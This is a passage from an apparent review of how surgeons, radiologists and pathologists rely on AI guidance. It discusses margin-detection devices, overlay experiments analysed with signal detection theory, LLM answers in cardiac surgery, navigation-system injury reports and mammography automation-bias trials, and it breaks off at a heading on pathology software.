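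This pattern is expected when one positive reading is enough to classify a whole face as positive. If 19% of faces have tumour at the margin, as in the earlier trial, the limit would prevent roughly 15 needless cuts for each additional tumour it missed. A surgeon should therefore prefer the limit to extra readings only if they consider a missed tumour less than about 15 times as bad as a needless cut. The number of readings works like a second threshold, which a surgeon can change by touching the tissue more often.

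Both versions still wrongly flag a large share of clean faces. Their figures are not strictly comparable, because the new study defined a positive margin by current guidelines instead of the 1 mm rule. The new study also had no comparison group, so it measured how accurate the readings were, but not how they affected patients.

### Claire leaves the image on the screen

Claire uses optical coherence tomography, which scans the removed tissue with near-infrared light and builds cross-sectional images to a depth of about 2 mm. A neural network classifies regions of the images as suspicious or not and highlights the suspicious ones. The surgeon can display all the marks, choose a "Show Less" setting with a higher threshold, or turn the marks off. The images remain visible in every setting.

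In its approval letter of 3 March 2026, the FDA (2026) describes Claire as a tool for use alongside the physician's own interpretation of the images and other standard methods. Seeing the image helps only if the surgeon can read it, and most surgeons are unfamiliar with these images. In the main trial, surgeons had classroom training and then practised on five to ten patients, with an expert from the manufacturer guiding them.

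The trial came closer to testing surgeons' judgement than MarginProbe's did. Surgeons learned whether a patient was in the Claire group only after they had completed the operation by their usual methods and declared it finished. If the patient was in that group, they examined the images and decided whether to take more tissue. The main analysis compared the margins of the same 206 patients before and after this step.

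After usual care, 35 of the 206 patients still had at least one positive margin that surgeons had not dealt with. After surgeons used Claire, 28 still did. The seven patients who benefited fully make up 3.4% of the total, significantly above the trial's goal of 1%. A false positive led to the removal of at least one slice of tissue in 67 patients.

Surgeons using Claire called 121 margins positive, and 16 of these contained tumour. Any extra cutting will remove some tumour by luck, but picking 121 of the 1,330 available margins at random would have found about six that contained tumour. The surgeons still missed 49 of the 65 margins that contained tumour.

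### What surgeons did with Claire's marks

The FDA's summary also reports how the software performed without a surgeon. For this analysis, a margin counted as positive if the software marked even one region on it, the same rule that MarginProbe uses. The FDA notes that surgeons are not meant to use Claire this way. At the standard setting, the software marked 970 of the 1,330 margins, and at "Show Less" it marked 388.

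A single mark doesn't show its score, but a surgeon can narrow it down by switching between the two settings. Marks that remain at "Show Less" have scores above 0.925, while those that disappear have scores between 0.75 and 0.925. Subtracting the FDA's counts for one setting from those for the other gives three levels of suspicion.

| Marks on the margin | Margins | Margins with tumour | Share with tumour |
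|---|---|---|---|
| None | 360 | 10 | 2.8% |
| Only at the standard setting | 582 | 27 | 4.6% |
| At both settings | 388 | 28 | 7.2% |

Margins with stronger marks were more likely to contain tumour, so the scores are informative. But even a margin with the strongest marks had only a 7.2% chance of containing tumour, partly because surgeons had already removed the tumour they could find by other means. A surgeon who saw "0.925" on the screen might easily take it for a 92.5% chance of cancer.

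Surgeons did not cut wherever the software marked something. Even at the stricter setting, the software marked 388 margins, more than three times as many as the surgeons called positive. When the surgeons called a margin positive, they were right 13.2% of the time, nearly twice the rate for the software's strongest marks. But by calling fewer margins positive, they also missed at least 12 of the 28 margins with tumour that the software marked at both settings.

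This looks more like disuse than overreliance, though surgeons had good reason to discount marks that were usually wrong. The protocol also encouraged restraint by limiting surgeons to two extra slices per wall and six per patient. The FDA's summary does not state which display setting surgeons used, and it describes no separate reader study comparing their interpretations of the same images with and without the marks. The trial therefore can't show whether the marks, the images or the second look helped surgeons find the extra tumours.

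The trial also could not show whether Claire falsely reassures surgeons, because they saw its images only after they had finished cutting by their usual methods. An unmarked image therefore could not lead them to skip a cut they had planned. In ordinary use, surgeons may look at Claire while they are still deciding what to cut. The FDA mentions the risk that they might then dismiss a suspicious finding from another method, and relies on training and labelling to prevent it. Under the label, surgeons should use Claire to find disease that other methods missed, never to rule out disease that those methods found.

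### FastGlioma gives a score

Binary output suits diffuse gliomas less well than some other tumours. These brain tumours spread into the surrounding brain without a clear edge, so a surgeon near the border needs to know how much tumour the tissue contains. Removing every tumour cell may be impossible without damaging the patient's speech or movement.

FastGlioma estimates the degree of tumour infiltration from a small sample of fresh tissue. A microscope images the sample with laser light, without the freezing or staining that a frozen section requires. The model returns a score in under ten seconds and can also produce a heatmap showing where in the sample the tumour cells appear to be. Kondepudi and colleagues, who described the system in *Nature* in 2024, tested it on 220 patients with diffuse glioma. On average, it gave the more infiltrated of two samples the higher score about 92% of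 the time.

Unlike MarginProbe's verdict, a score lets surgeons set their own threshold for cutting. But the 92% figure measures only how well the score ranks tissue, not whether surgeons would make better decisions with it than with a simple warning, or whether they would notice when the score was wrong.

### The practical case for simple displays

Time is one reason to keep a display simple. In the MarginProbe trial, taking five to eight readings on each of six faces, or 30 to 48 in total, took about five minutes. Surgeons therefore had a new reading every six to ten seconds. Few people could weigh 48 separate scores at that pace, so the device has to summarise them. But it could show the highest score on each face, or the number of positive readings, instead of a single word, and either would take no longer to read.

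Surgeons also have limited attention to spare while operating. Lia, Kewalramani and colleagues, in *The SMART-OR Framework for Implementing Artificial Intelligence in the Operating Room*, interviewed surgeons, trainees, nurses and biomedical engineers about a system that colours safe and unsafe areas during gallbladder removal. One surgeon warned that clinically irrelevant information could make such a tool a distraction "more often than not". Another thought a sudden warning would be useful during a routine case, when a surgeon might be working almost on autopilot. Such an alert has to be simple enough to understand at once.

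The interviewees disagreed on how simple the display should be. Some wanted to see the coloured overlay only when the system was at least 90% confident. Others wanted an intermediate yellow zone that would prompt them to slow down. Some would leave the overlay on throughout, while others would switch it on briefly to check their position. Several feared overreliance, and one asked whether a surgeon might cut the bile duct after the system had wrongly marked the area as safe. Hiding everything below 90% confidence would reduce clutter, but it could worsen overreliance if surgeons assumed unmarked areas were safe.

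A binary display matches the decision whether to cut, which is another argument for using one, but surgeons in the MarginProbe trial also chose how thick a slice to take. A score might have helped them take a thin slice after a doubtful reading and a thicker one after a strong reading. However, the probe measures only tissue near the surface, so a stronger reading would not necessarily mean that the tumour extended deeper.

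Developers may also prefer false alarms to missed tumours, which could mean a second operation. Schnabel and colleagues explain that MarginProbe's designers emphasised sensitivity, expecting specificity to fall as a result. That explains where they set the threshold but not why they hid the score, since a device could use the same threshold to trigger an alert and still show how far above it the reading was.

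Surgeons seem to want more help with seeing than with deciding. Badaloni, Kuiper and colleagues (2026), in *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?*, surveyed 53 surgeons on five continents, using video of robotic operations on the upper digestive tract. The surgeons rated anatomy recognition and risk detection most useful, with average scores of 4.57 and 4.45, compared with 3.51 for guidance on decisions. By that standard, Claire's marks on an image are closer to what surgeons want than an instruction to cut. But 79% of the respondents had never used an AI tool during an operation, so most were judging functions they had not tried in practice.

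## What surgeons do when the guidance is wrong

Surgeons in the margin-device trials had little chance to catch a device's mistakes. Morais, Godbole and colleagues (*Surgical Endoscopy*, 2026) tested more directly whether surgeons catch wrong guidance. They asked 19 surgeons to judge overlays on 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder removals. The overlays suggested where to cut, imitating the output of an AI system, and some were wrong. According to *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), a summary of the experiment in the surgical newsletter STITCHES, the surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong overlays (60.6%) and 76.9% of the correct ones.

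### What the surgeons' review achieved

The summary also gives an overall accuracy of 65.4%. If accepting a correct overlay and rejecting a wrong one both count as right decisions, the surgeons must have judged about 160 correct overlays, which gives the following totals.

| | Correct overlay | Wrong overlay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 123 | 43 | 166 |
| Rejected | 37 | 28 | 65 |
| Total | 160 | 71 | 231 |

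Someone who accepted every overlay would have been right 160 times out of 231 (69%), slightly more often than the surgeons were. The surgeons rejected 28 wrong overlays but also 37 correct ones. Their review was worthwhile if following a wrong overlay is more than about 1.3 times as bad as rejecting a correct one. In gallbladder surgery it probably is, since a cut in the wrong place can injure the bile duct. Even so, the review was a weak safeguard, because 26% of the overlays the surgeons accepted were wrong, compared with about 31% of all overlays.

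### Poor discrimination or a readiness to accept

A surgeon might accept a wrong overlay because it looks right, or because they tend to accept whatever the system suggests. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made on uncertain evidence, offers a way to separate these causes. It assumes that the surgeon judges how sound each overlay looks and accepts those above a personal cutoff. It also assumes that correct overlays look sounder on average, but that some wrong ones look sounder than some correct ones.

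The measure d-prime, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(share of correct overlays accepted) − z(share of wrong overlays accepted)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For this experiment,

d′ = z(0.769) − z(0.606) = 0.74 − 0.27 = 0.47

Someone who could not tell correct overlays from wrong ones would have a d′ of 0, whether they accepted 90% of both kinds or 10% of both. A value of 0.47 is only slightly better.

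The criterion measures readiness to accept guidance and is the average of the two z values with the sign reversed. It is 0 for someone who leans neither way and −0.50 for these surgeons, who leaned towards accepting. The table compares them with two hypothetical groups.

| | Correct overlays accepted | Wrong overlays accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons in the experiment | 77% | 61% |
| Same d′, no lean towards accepting | 59% | 41% |
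| Same lean, d′ of 2 | 93% | 31% |

Without their bias towards accepting overlays, the surgeons would still have accepted about 41% of the wrong ones, so difficulty telling wrong overlays from correct ones explains most of the problem. They would also have rejected many more of the correct overlays. Some bias towards accepting was sensible because most of the overlays were correct.

A warning that only makes surgeons more suspicious lowers the acceptance rates for both good and bad suggestions and leaves d′ unchanged. To raise d′, a display has to help surgeons tell good suggestions from bad ones. A confidence level beside each overlay might do that, but the newsletter mentions no comparison with a graded display, so we can't tell from the acceptance rates whether one would have helped.

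The estimate of d′ is also imprecise. If every judgement were independent, the data would be compatible with values from about 0.1 to 0.8. The real uncertainty is larger because each surgeon judged several overlays and several surgeons probably judged the same ones.

### From still frames to an operation

The surgeons in this experiment were looking at still frames, so they couldn't pull on the tissue, change the camera angle or dissect a little further to see where a duct led, all of which would help expose a bad suggestion. But they also had no bleeding to control and no patient to harm. These differences could make the acceptance rate higher or lower than it would be during an operation.

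The overlays were wrong about 31% of the time, which might have made the surgeons more suspicious than a usually reliable product would. The overlays' errors may also have differed from those of a real AI system. The experiment would overstate the danger if the wrong overlays were subtler than typical AI errors, and understate it if they were more obvious.

Not all of the 43 acceptances count as overreliance either, because overreliance requires that the person could have known better. A surgeon who would have chosen the same bad line unaided has made an ordinary surgical mistake. As in the MarginProbe trial, the results do not show what each surgeon would have done without the device's advice, so nobody can count how often a wrong overlay replaced a good choice.

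### Cardiac surgeons and persuasive answers

Surgeons also miss errors in much more detailed output. In *Blinded two-phase evaluation of large language models in complex cardiac surgery*, Leon, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to answer questions about 15 difficult cases. Three senior surgeons had written the cases and a reference answer for each. Five other senior surgeons marked each model's answers "yes" or "no" on ten criteria, such as patient safety. They then read the reference answers and could revise their ratings.

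The surgeons changed 7.57% of all ratings from yes to no and 2.59% from no to yes. Leon and colleagues call the first change overacceptance, meaning that the surgeon first approved an answer and later found it flawed. On the five most heavily weighted criteria, which included patient safety, the surgeons changed 10.16% of ratings from yes to no.

These percentages are shares of all ratings, including those of good answers, so they can't be compared with the 60.6% in the gallbladder experiment. The patient safety ratings allow a closer comparison. By the second round, 49.3% of them were "no", and 9.46% of all safety ratings had changed from yes to no. The surgeons had therefore given about four-fifths of their final "no" ratings before they saw the reference answers, and they judged the remaining fifth unsafe only afterward.

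The missed errors could be serious. In one case, the models had to choose the ring size for a mitral valve repair. The reference answer was 36–38 mm, but four of the five models recommended 30–32 mm and supported it with step-by-step reasoning and references to the anatomy. In another case, a patient's circulation was failing after a Fontan procedure, an operation that sends blood from the veins directly to the lungs. The reference answer was to give fluid. GPT-4 recommended a diuretic, which removes fluid, in an otherwise largely correct analysis.

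Both examples suggest that overreliance doesn't require a binary format. Some surgeons approved the conclusion even though they had a full written argument to inspect. Leon and colleagues suggest that fluent, well-organised answers discourage scrutiny. Their experiment can't confirm this, because no group of surgeons rated the same recommendations without the reasoning.

Poor agreement between the five surgeons is another reason for caution. It was 0.08 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and it rose only to 0.13 after they read the reference answers. Some revisions may therefore reflect deference to the colleagues who wrote those answers, which is itself a kind of reliance. The surgeons also never answered the questions unaided, so the study can't show whether the models made anyone's decisions worse.

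*Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as the first direct evidence on how heart and chest surgeons work with AI. The evidence is direct in that surgeons judged real AI answers. But they were grading written answers against explicit criteria, which may have made them more critical than they would be when using the same tool for help. Newer language models also outperform the five in the study, so its error rates are a poor guide to current systems.

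### Injury reports from a navigation system

Reports from actual operations rarely show why something went wrong. The best-known case involves TruDi, a navigation system that shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021, Acclarent, which distributed the system, announced that its software would use machine learning to identify parts of the anatomy and calculate the shortest valid path between two points.

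*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters article republished by Tuoi Tre News, compares reports about TruDi from before and after AI was added. During the roughly three years that TruDi was on the market without AI, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one patient injury. After AI was added, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to these reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, and most of the injuries allegedly involved wrong information about an instrument's location. One patient reportedly leaked cerebrospinal fluid, and another suffered a puncture at the base of the skull. Two others allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

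Both stroke patients sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. Acclarent denied the allegations and said it had not designed or manufactured the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, said that the reports show only that surgeons were using a TruDi system when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the system or its AI to any injury. Reuters could not verify the patients' claims, and both lawsuits were ongoing when it published its article in February 2026.

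The rise from eight reports to at least 100 doesn't establish that the AI was at fault. The totals do not include the number of operations, so heavier use of the system could account for some of the increase. The FDA also warns that its reports often lack detail, that several may describe the same incident, and that they are not enough on their own to assign blame. Of at least 1,401 reports about devices on the agency's list of AI products, Reuters found that at least 115 mentioned a problem with software, algorithms or programming.

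The type of error is also unclear. A navigation system has to track the instrument and match its position to the patient's scan, and a fault in either step could mislead a surgeon whether or not the software used AI.

Even a proven AI fault would not prove overreliance. In one of the stroke cases, the patient's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". If so, the surgeon may have trusted a false position on the screen. But surgeons use navigation because they can't see behind the bone. To show overreliance, an investigator would have to establish whether the surgeon could have noticed the error from the camera view, the anatomy or the feel of the instrument. The reports are a good reason to investigate the system, but they contain little evidence about how surgeons use it.

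### Conditions in the operating room

Several features of surgery could make overreliance more or less likely than in these experiments, and time pressure has the most direct evidence. Velicki and colleagues argue that it amplifies automation bias in surgery. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) tested 28 pathology experts and found that time pressure did not make the bias more frequent but appeared to make it more severe. Surgeons also make mistakes under time pressure without any AI. OR Manager's *Surgeon biases and mental shortcuts risk patient safety* (2025) describes a review of 21 studies in which some biases arose when surgeons had to make rapid judgements. A surgeon with several minutes to consider a margin may behave differently from one trying to stop a bleed.

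Surgeons could rely more on the guidance when their hands are occupied, because checking it is harder. A surgeon holding instruments can't easily scroll through an image or repeat a reading, and may have to ask a colleague to do it. This is an inference from how surgeons work, and no experiment cited here tests it. In Skitka's flight simulator study, students with and without the automated aid had the same tracking task, so the results can't show whether being busy made them rely on the aid more.

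Seeing the tissue directly should reduce reliance, since the surgeon can compare the guidance with the anatomy. This helps less when the disease is microscopic, as at a tumour margin, and fails when the surgeon misreads the anatomy. Hashimoto and colleagues cite a 2003 report by Way and colleagues, which found that surgeons injured bile ducts because of their own visual shortcuts. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that a surgeon who has already settled on an interpretation may notice only the AI output that supports it. A wrong overlay that matched the surgeon's mistake would seem to confirm it.

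Researchers have tested a real AI overlay on recorded operations, though not specifically in cases where it was wrong. In *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, surgeons watched videos with or without the overlay and noted when they believed an injury had occurred. For one video, recognition was 6.7 percentage points higher with the overlay, but the uncertainty ranged from 7.4 points lower to 20.8 points higher. Among surgeons with a specialist certificate in keyhole surgery, 70.4% recognised the injury with the overlay and 84.6% without it. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it might also mean that an overlay sometimes distracts experts from their usual way of searching an image.

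*Do segmentation metrics reflect clinical reality* compared surgeons' opinions of anatomical overlays with standard accuracy measures and found that novices tended to rate the overlays more leniently than experienced surgeons did. This suggests that experience helps surgeons see what is wrong with an overlay, though it does not prove that novices would follow a wrong one.

Fear of an irreversible mistake might lead a surgeon to check the AI's output more carefully or to welcome its reassurance, and none of these experiments varied whether a decision could be undone. The consequences of accepting a wrong suggestion are easier to predict. A radiologist may have time to correct the report before anyone acts on it, while a surgeon who cuts the wrong duct can only try to repair it. Leivaditis and colleagues therefore emphasise whether a surgeon can recognise a failure, interrupt the system and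 rescue the patient in time. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of AI for gallbladder surgery, favours uses that avoid the problem, such as finding the important part of a video for review after the operation.

Late feedback makes it harder for surgeons to learn when to trust a device. By the time the pathology report on a breast margin arrives, the surgeon may no longer remember the device's reading or what else suggested tumour. People can also fail to notice that a system is getting worse while they are using it. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes an experiment in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI system whose accuracy the researchers reduced in steps from 90% to zero. Their own accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% volunteered that the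 system had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked. More than a third of the physicians were still in training, and real systems rarely fail so abruptly. A slower decline would probably be harder to notice, especially for a surgeon who sees only one or two results a week and waits days to find out whether each was right.

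## Radiology experiments on wrong suggestions

Wrong advice is easier to study in radiology than in surgery. Researchers can show many radiologists the same image, show it again weeks later with different advice, and check every answer against a biopsy or years of follow-up. Much of this work uses mammograms (breast X-rays).

### The Dratsch experiment

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with help from a simulated AI system that they believed was real. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks. Category 1 is normal, 2 is a harmless finding, and 3 is a probably harmless finding that needs another look in a few months. Categories 4 and 5 mean increasing suspicion of cancer and usually lead to a biopsy.

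The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category.

| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, more experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced were right less than half the time. The least experienced were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated the danger.

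The ten correct suggestions gave the radiologists good reason to trust the system. A system that is wrong 30% of the time has only about a 3% chance of getting ten cases in a row right. A radiologist who judged the system by its record would have expected far fewer errors than it went on to make, so some of the deference was a reasonable response to misleading evidence. Something similar could happen in a hospital where a product works well for months and then is used on a kind of case it handles badly.

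In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that 12 errors in 40 cases is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The high error rate could have made radiologists either more or less likely to follow a wrong suggestion. Frequent errors give them more chances to become suspicious, so they might follow a rare error even more readily. The experiment shows that radiologists at every level can be misled, but its percentages don't estimate how often this happens in practice.

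The experiment also had no unaided readings for comparison, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reported, so the gap between 79.7% and 19.8% combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. The scoring was strict too, because a radiologist who chose category 4 when the answer was 5 was counted as wrong, although either category would normally lead to a biopsy.

BI-RADS has several levels, so these radiologists were following graded output, and the binary format can't explain their errors. But the category conveyed only how suspicious the mammogram looked, not how sure the system was. A mistaken "4" therefore looked as certain as a correct one, and a binary verdict has the same weakness.

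### Comparing radiologists with and without AI

Later studies added a comparison with unaided reading. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, first alone and later with AI. The AI gave its recommendations on a scale like BI-RADS, and the researchers secretly moved 30% of them by one category.

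According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the radiologists followed the altered advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before deciding. When they decided first, they changed a correct answer to match the wrong advice in 33.9% of cases. The second figure is better evidence of overreliance, because these radiologists had already answered correctly. It also suggests that deciding first offers little protection if the radiologist can still change the answer.

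*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used a commercial AI system and its real errors. Ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again with it six weeks later. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 healthy cases that it had wrongly flagged.

On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. On the AI's false alarms, their specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it.

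The output format may help explain this. The software showed a score for any region it rated at least 10 out of 100, and nothing for regions below that. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with three marks, two scored 35 and one scored 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something suspicious on it when working alone, but only two did so with AI. The low scores may have reassured them. When the AI missed a cancer, readers had no score to judge, because the display was binary at the threshold and a region rated 9 looked the same as one rated zero.

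A simpler explanation is that the readers recalled fewer women for further tests in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity even if they ignored the scores. Since everyone first read the cases without the AI, the experiment also can't separate the effect of the AI from that of a second reading.

Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. On cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) quotes the researchers' view that readers searched less when the AI failed to highlight the right area. However, a drop of about 6% in the fixation rate seems too small to explain all of the lost sensitivity. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and judged it harmless because the AI had not marked it.

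AI also improves performance by directing radiologists' attention. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, a 2025 experiment with 150 mammograms, radiologists were more accurate on average with AI than without it. With AI, they also spent more time looking at regions that contained cancer, according to the Radiological Society of North America. But focusing on the areas the software marks could lead a radiologist to overlook a cancer it has missed.

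### The effect of experience

In the experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, the least experienced radiologists followed wrong advice in 41.7% of cases and the most experienced in 30.0%, though each group had only two people. Other studies found a larger difference.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms, or bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans. Half the scans had at least one false mark from a commercial AI system. The three least experienced radiologists rated the falsely marked vessels as certainly clear 63.3% of the time without AI but only 23.3% of the time with it. The three most experienced did so 63.3% of the time in both conditions.

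The AI still helped the least experienced group find aneurysms. They found 69% without it and all of them with it, but their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, a drop that could be due to chance in such a small study. Two radiologists also said they would feel obliged to follow up the AI's findings for legal reasons even if they doubted them.

Numerical scores did not prevent overreliance among beginners either. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 trainee radiologists read descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with a percentage risk of cancer and a short interpretation. The wrong estimates differed from the correct ones by 33 to 80 percentage points. Early trainees chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was correct and 45.3% when it was wrong. For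 advanced trainees, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%.

The advanced trainees also had very little confidence in the wrong estimates, while the early trainees had moderate confidence in them. Numerical estimates are useful only to readers who can tell when they don't fit the case. Reading a description is easier than finding a tumour in an image, so these results may overstate how well advanced trainees would do with real mammograms. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, which used heatmaps and binary diagnoses, also found that wrong advice reduced accuracy more among students than among participants overall.

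Experience seems to protect people from false marks better than from missing ones. The most experienced radiologists in Kim's study ignored the false marks, but the readers Taib and colleagues tested had years of practice and still missed cancers that the AI had not marked. Similarly, training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors among the students in Skitka's flight simulator. Experts can examine a false mark and reject it, but a missing mark gives them no reason to look again. For a surgeon, the equivalent is a negative reading just before closing the wound.

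### When radiologists overrule the AI

Some studies found little sign that people defer to AI more than to one another. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) gave four radiologists mammograms that a first reader had already marked. The first reader, chosen at random, was either an AI system or one of five other radiologists, and the marks looked the same either way. The odds that the second radiologist would correct a wrong first reading were about twice as high when the reading came from the AI.

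This does not necessarily mean they distrusted the AI, because most of the difference came from its false alarms, some of which were easy to recognise. The radiologists corrected 63% of its false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those about harmless masses. The AI also raised more false alarms than the human first readers did, so despite the extra scrutiny, final decisions were less accurate after an AI reading (80.8%) than after a human one (85.0%).

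Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it came from an AI system or a human expert. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general readiness to accept advice.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite error, using past mammograms from 50,000 women at two London screening centres. In the UK, two people normally read each mammogram. The researchers replaced the second reader with an AI system, and pairs of human readers settled disagreements. At one centre, the pairs also reviewed cases in which both the AI and the first reader recommended recalling the woman.

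These pairs removed most of the false alarms, raising specificity from 88.2% to 96.8%. But they also overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers. The other 80 were found later, and accepting the AI's advice might have led to earlier treatment for those women. Some of the rejections were understandable, because the AI had failed to mark the right place in 36 of the 84 women whose cancer location experts had recorded. A surgeon might also dismiss a correct warning about a specimen because the device points to the wrong part of it.

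### The Swedish screening trial

These experiments included far more AI errors than a radiologist would normally see. To test whether AI helps in ordinary screening, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to mammography screening with or without it. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published in *The Lancet*.

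Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% when two radiologists read each mammogram without it. The rest were interval cancers, diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round. The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, and AI reduced the reading workload by about 44%.

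The software, Transpara, gave radiologists a score from 1 to 10 for each examination and highlighted suspicious findings, rather than giving a single verdict. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. This threshold determined how many radiologists would read the mammogram, not what they should conclude. A hospital could use a margin device in a similar way, with a high reading prompting the surgeon to ask for a frozen section.

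The trial compared two complete ways of working, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the scores, the highlighted findings or the allocation of readers. Its main results also don't show how often radiologists caught the AI's mistakes, which matters most for women whose cancers received low scores. When researchers applied the same version of Transpara to past mammograms, it gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening but only 45.0% of interval cancers. If the Swedish trial's figures were similar, more than half of the interval cancers in the AI group came from examinations that only one radiologist had read.

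Many interval cancers are invisible at screening, but radiologists might have found some of the others if they had worked without AI or with a second reader. The trial's interval cancer rate reflects the net effect of any such misses and the cancers that AI helped to find earlier, so neither number can be calculated from it.

### How average gains can hide missed errors

*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026) tested 231 emergency physicians on chest X-rays, using an AI system that was right in every case. Physicians diagnosed or would have ordered a CT scan for 54.8% of patients with a subtle collapsed lung before seeing the AI's output, and 85.0% after. Because the AI made no errors, the study could measure only the benefit of correct advice, not whether these physicians would catch a mistake.

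A short calculation shows how both effects can occur together. Suppose that 1,000 women with cancer attend screening and that radiologists working alone would find 71% of the cancers. With AI, they find 81% of the cancers that it marks and 39% of those that it misses. If the AI misses a share m of all cancers, the share that radiologists find is

(1 − m) × 81% + m × 39%

Taib and colleagues found the 71% and 39% figures for cancers the AI missed. The 81% figure is an assumption, and so is the use of 71% for cancers the AI marks.

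| Cancers the AI misses | Extra cancers found because of its marks | Cancers lost because it missed them | Total found with AI | Total found without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 16 | 789 | 710 |
| 10% | 90 | 32 | 768 | 710 |
| 20% | 80 | 64 | 726 | 710 |
| 30% | 70 | 96 | 684 | 710 |

The AI increases the total number of cancers found as long as it misses fewer than about 24% of them. In every row, radiologists catch little more than half as many of the AI's misses as they would reading the same mammograms unaided. If the AI misses 10% of cancers, radiologists find 58 more overall than they would alone, but they miss 32 that they would have found without it, a loss that a trial reporting only the total would not show.

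Radiologists may become less careful as the AI improves, which the table does not account for. Suppose a new version misses only 5% of cancers, but radiologists trust it so much that they find only 10% of the ones it misses. They would still find about 775 cancers in total, more than with the old version that missed 20%. A more accurate AI is therefore worth some loss of vigilance if its errors become rare enough.

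The AI could get worse after people have stopped checking it. If its miss rate returned to 20% while radiologists still caught only 10% of its misses, they would find 668 cancers with its help, fewer than the 710 they would find alone. Such a change is plausible. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography system at 12 UK sites without letting it affect patients' care, the new data differed enough from the old to require a new threshold.

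Hall quotes the radiologist Paola Clauser as warning that even experienced colleagues might overlook a change in performance after an update to the AI or the mammography machine. Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly test its system on a separate set of cases typical of its own patients. Hospitals that use margin devices could check them more easily, since a pathologist already examines the removed tissue and the hospital could compare each pathology report with the device's reading.

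## Pathology software that says suspicious or not suspicious

Hospitals can check a margin device against the pathology report, but some pathologists now use AI when they write that report. Paige Prostate, which looks for cancer in prostate biopsies, gives them a binary result. It was the first AI-based pathology product to receive the FDA's authorization for a new type of device, according to CAP TODAY's *Paige Prostate software receives FDA approval* (2021).

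A prostate biopsy often consists of 12 to 14 thin cores of tissue, which laboratory staff stain and mount on slides. Like the slide-reading software described earlier, Paige Prostate compares a score for each slide with a fixed threshold and displays only "suspicious" or "not suspicious". It also marks the single point most likely to contain cancer, but only on slides it labels suspicious.

According to the FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics hosts online, pathologists should first examine the whole slide and reach their own diagnosis, and only then turn on the software's output. If the software flags a slide they had not diagnosed as cancer, they should look again, starting at the marked point.

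### The software on its own

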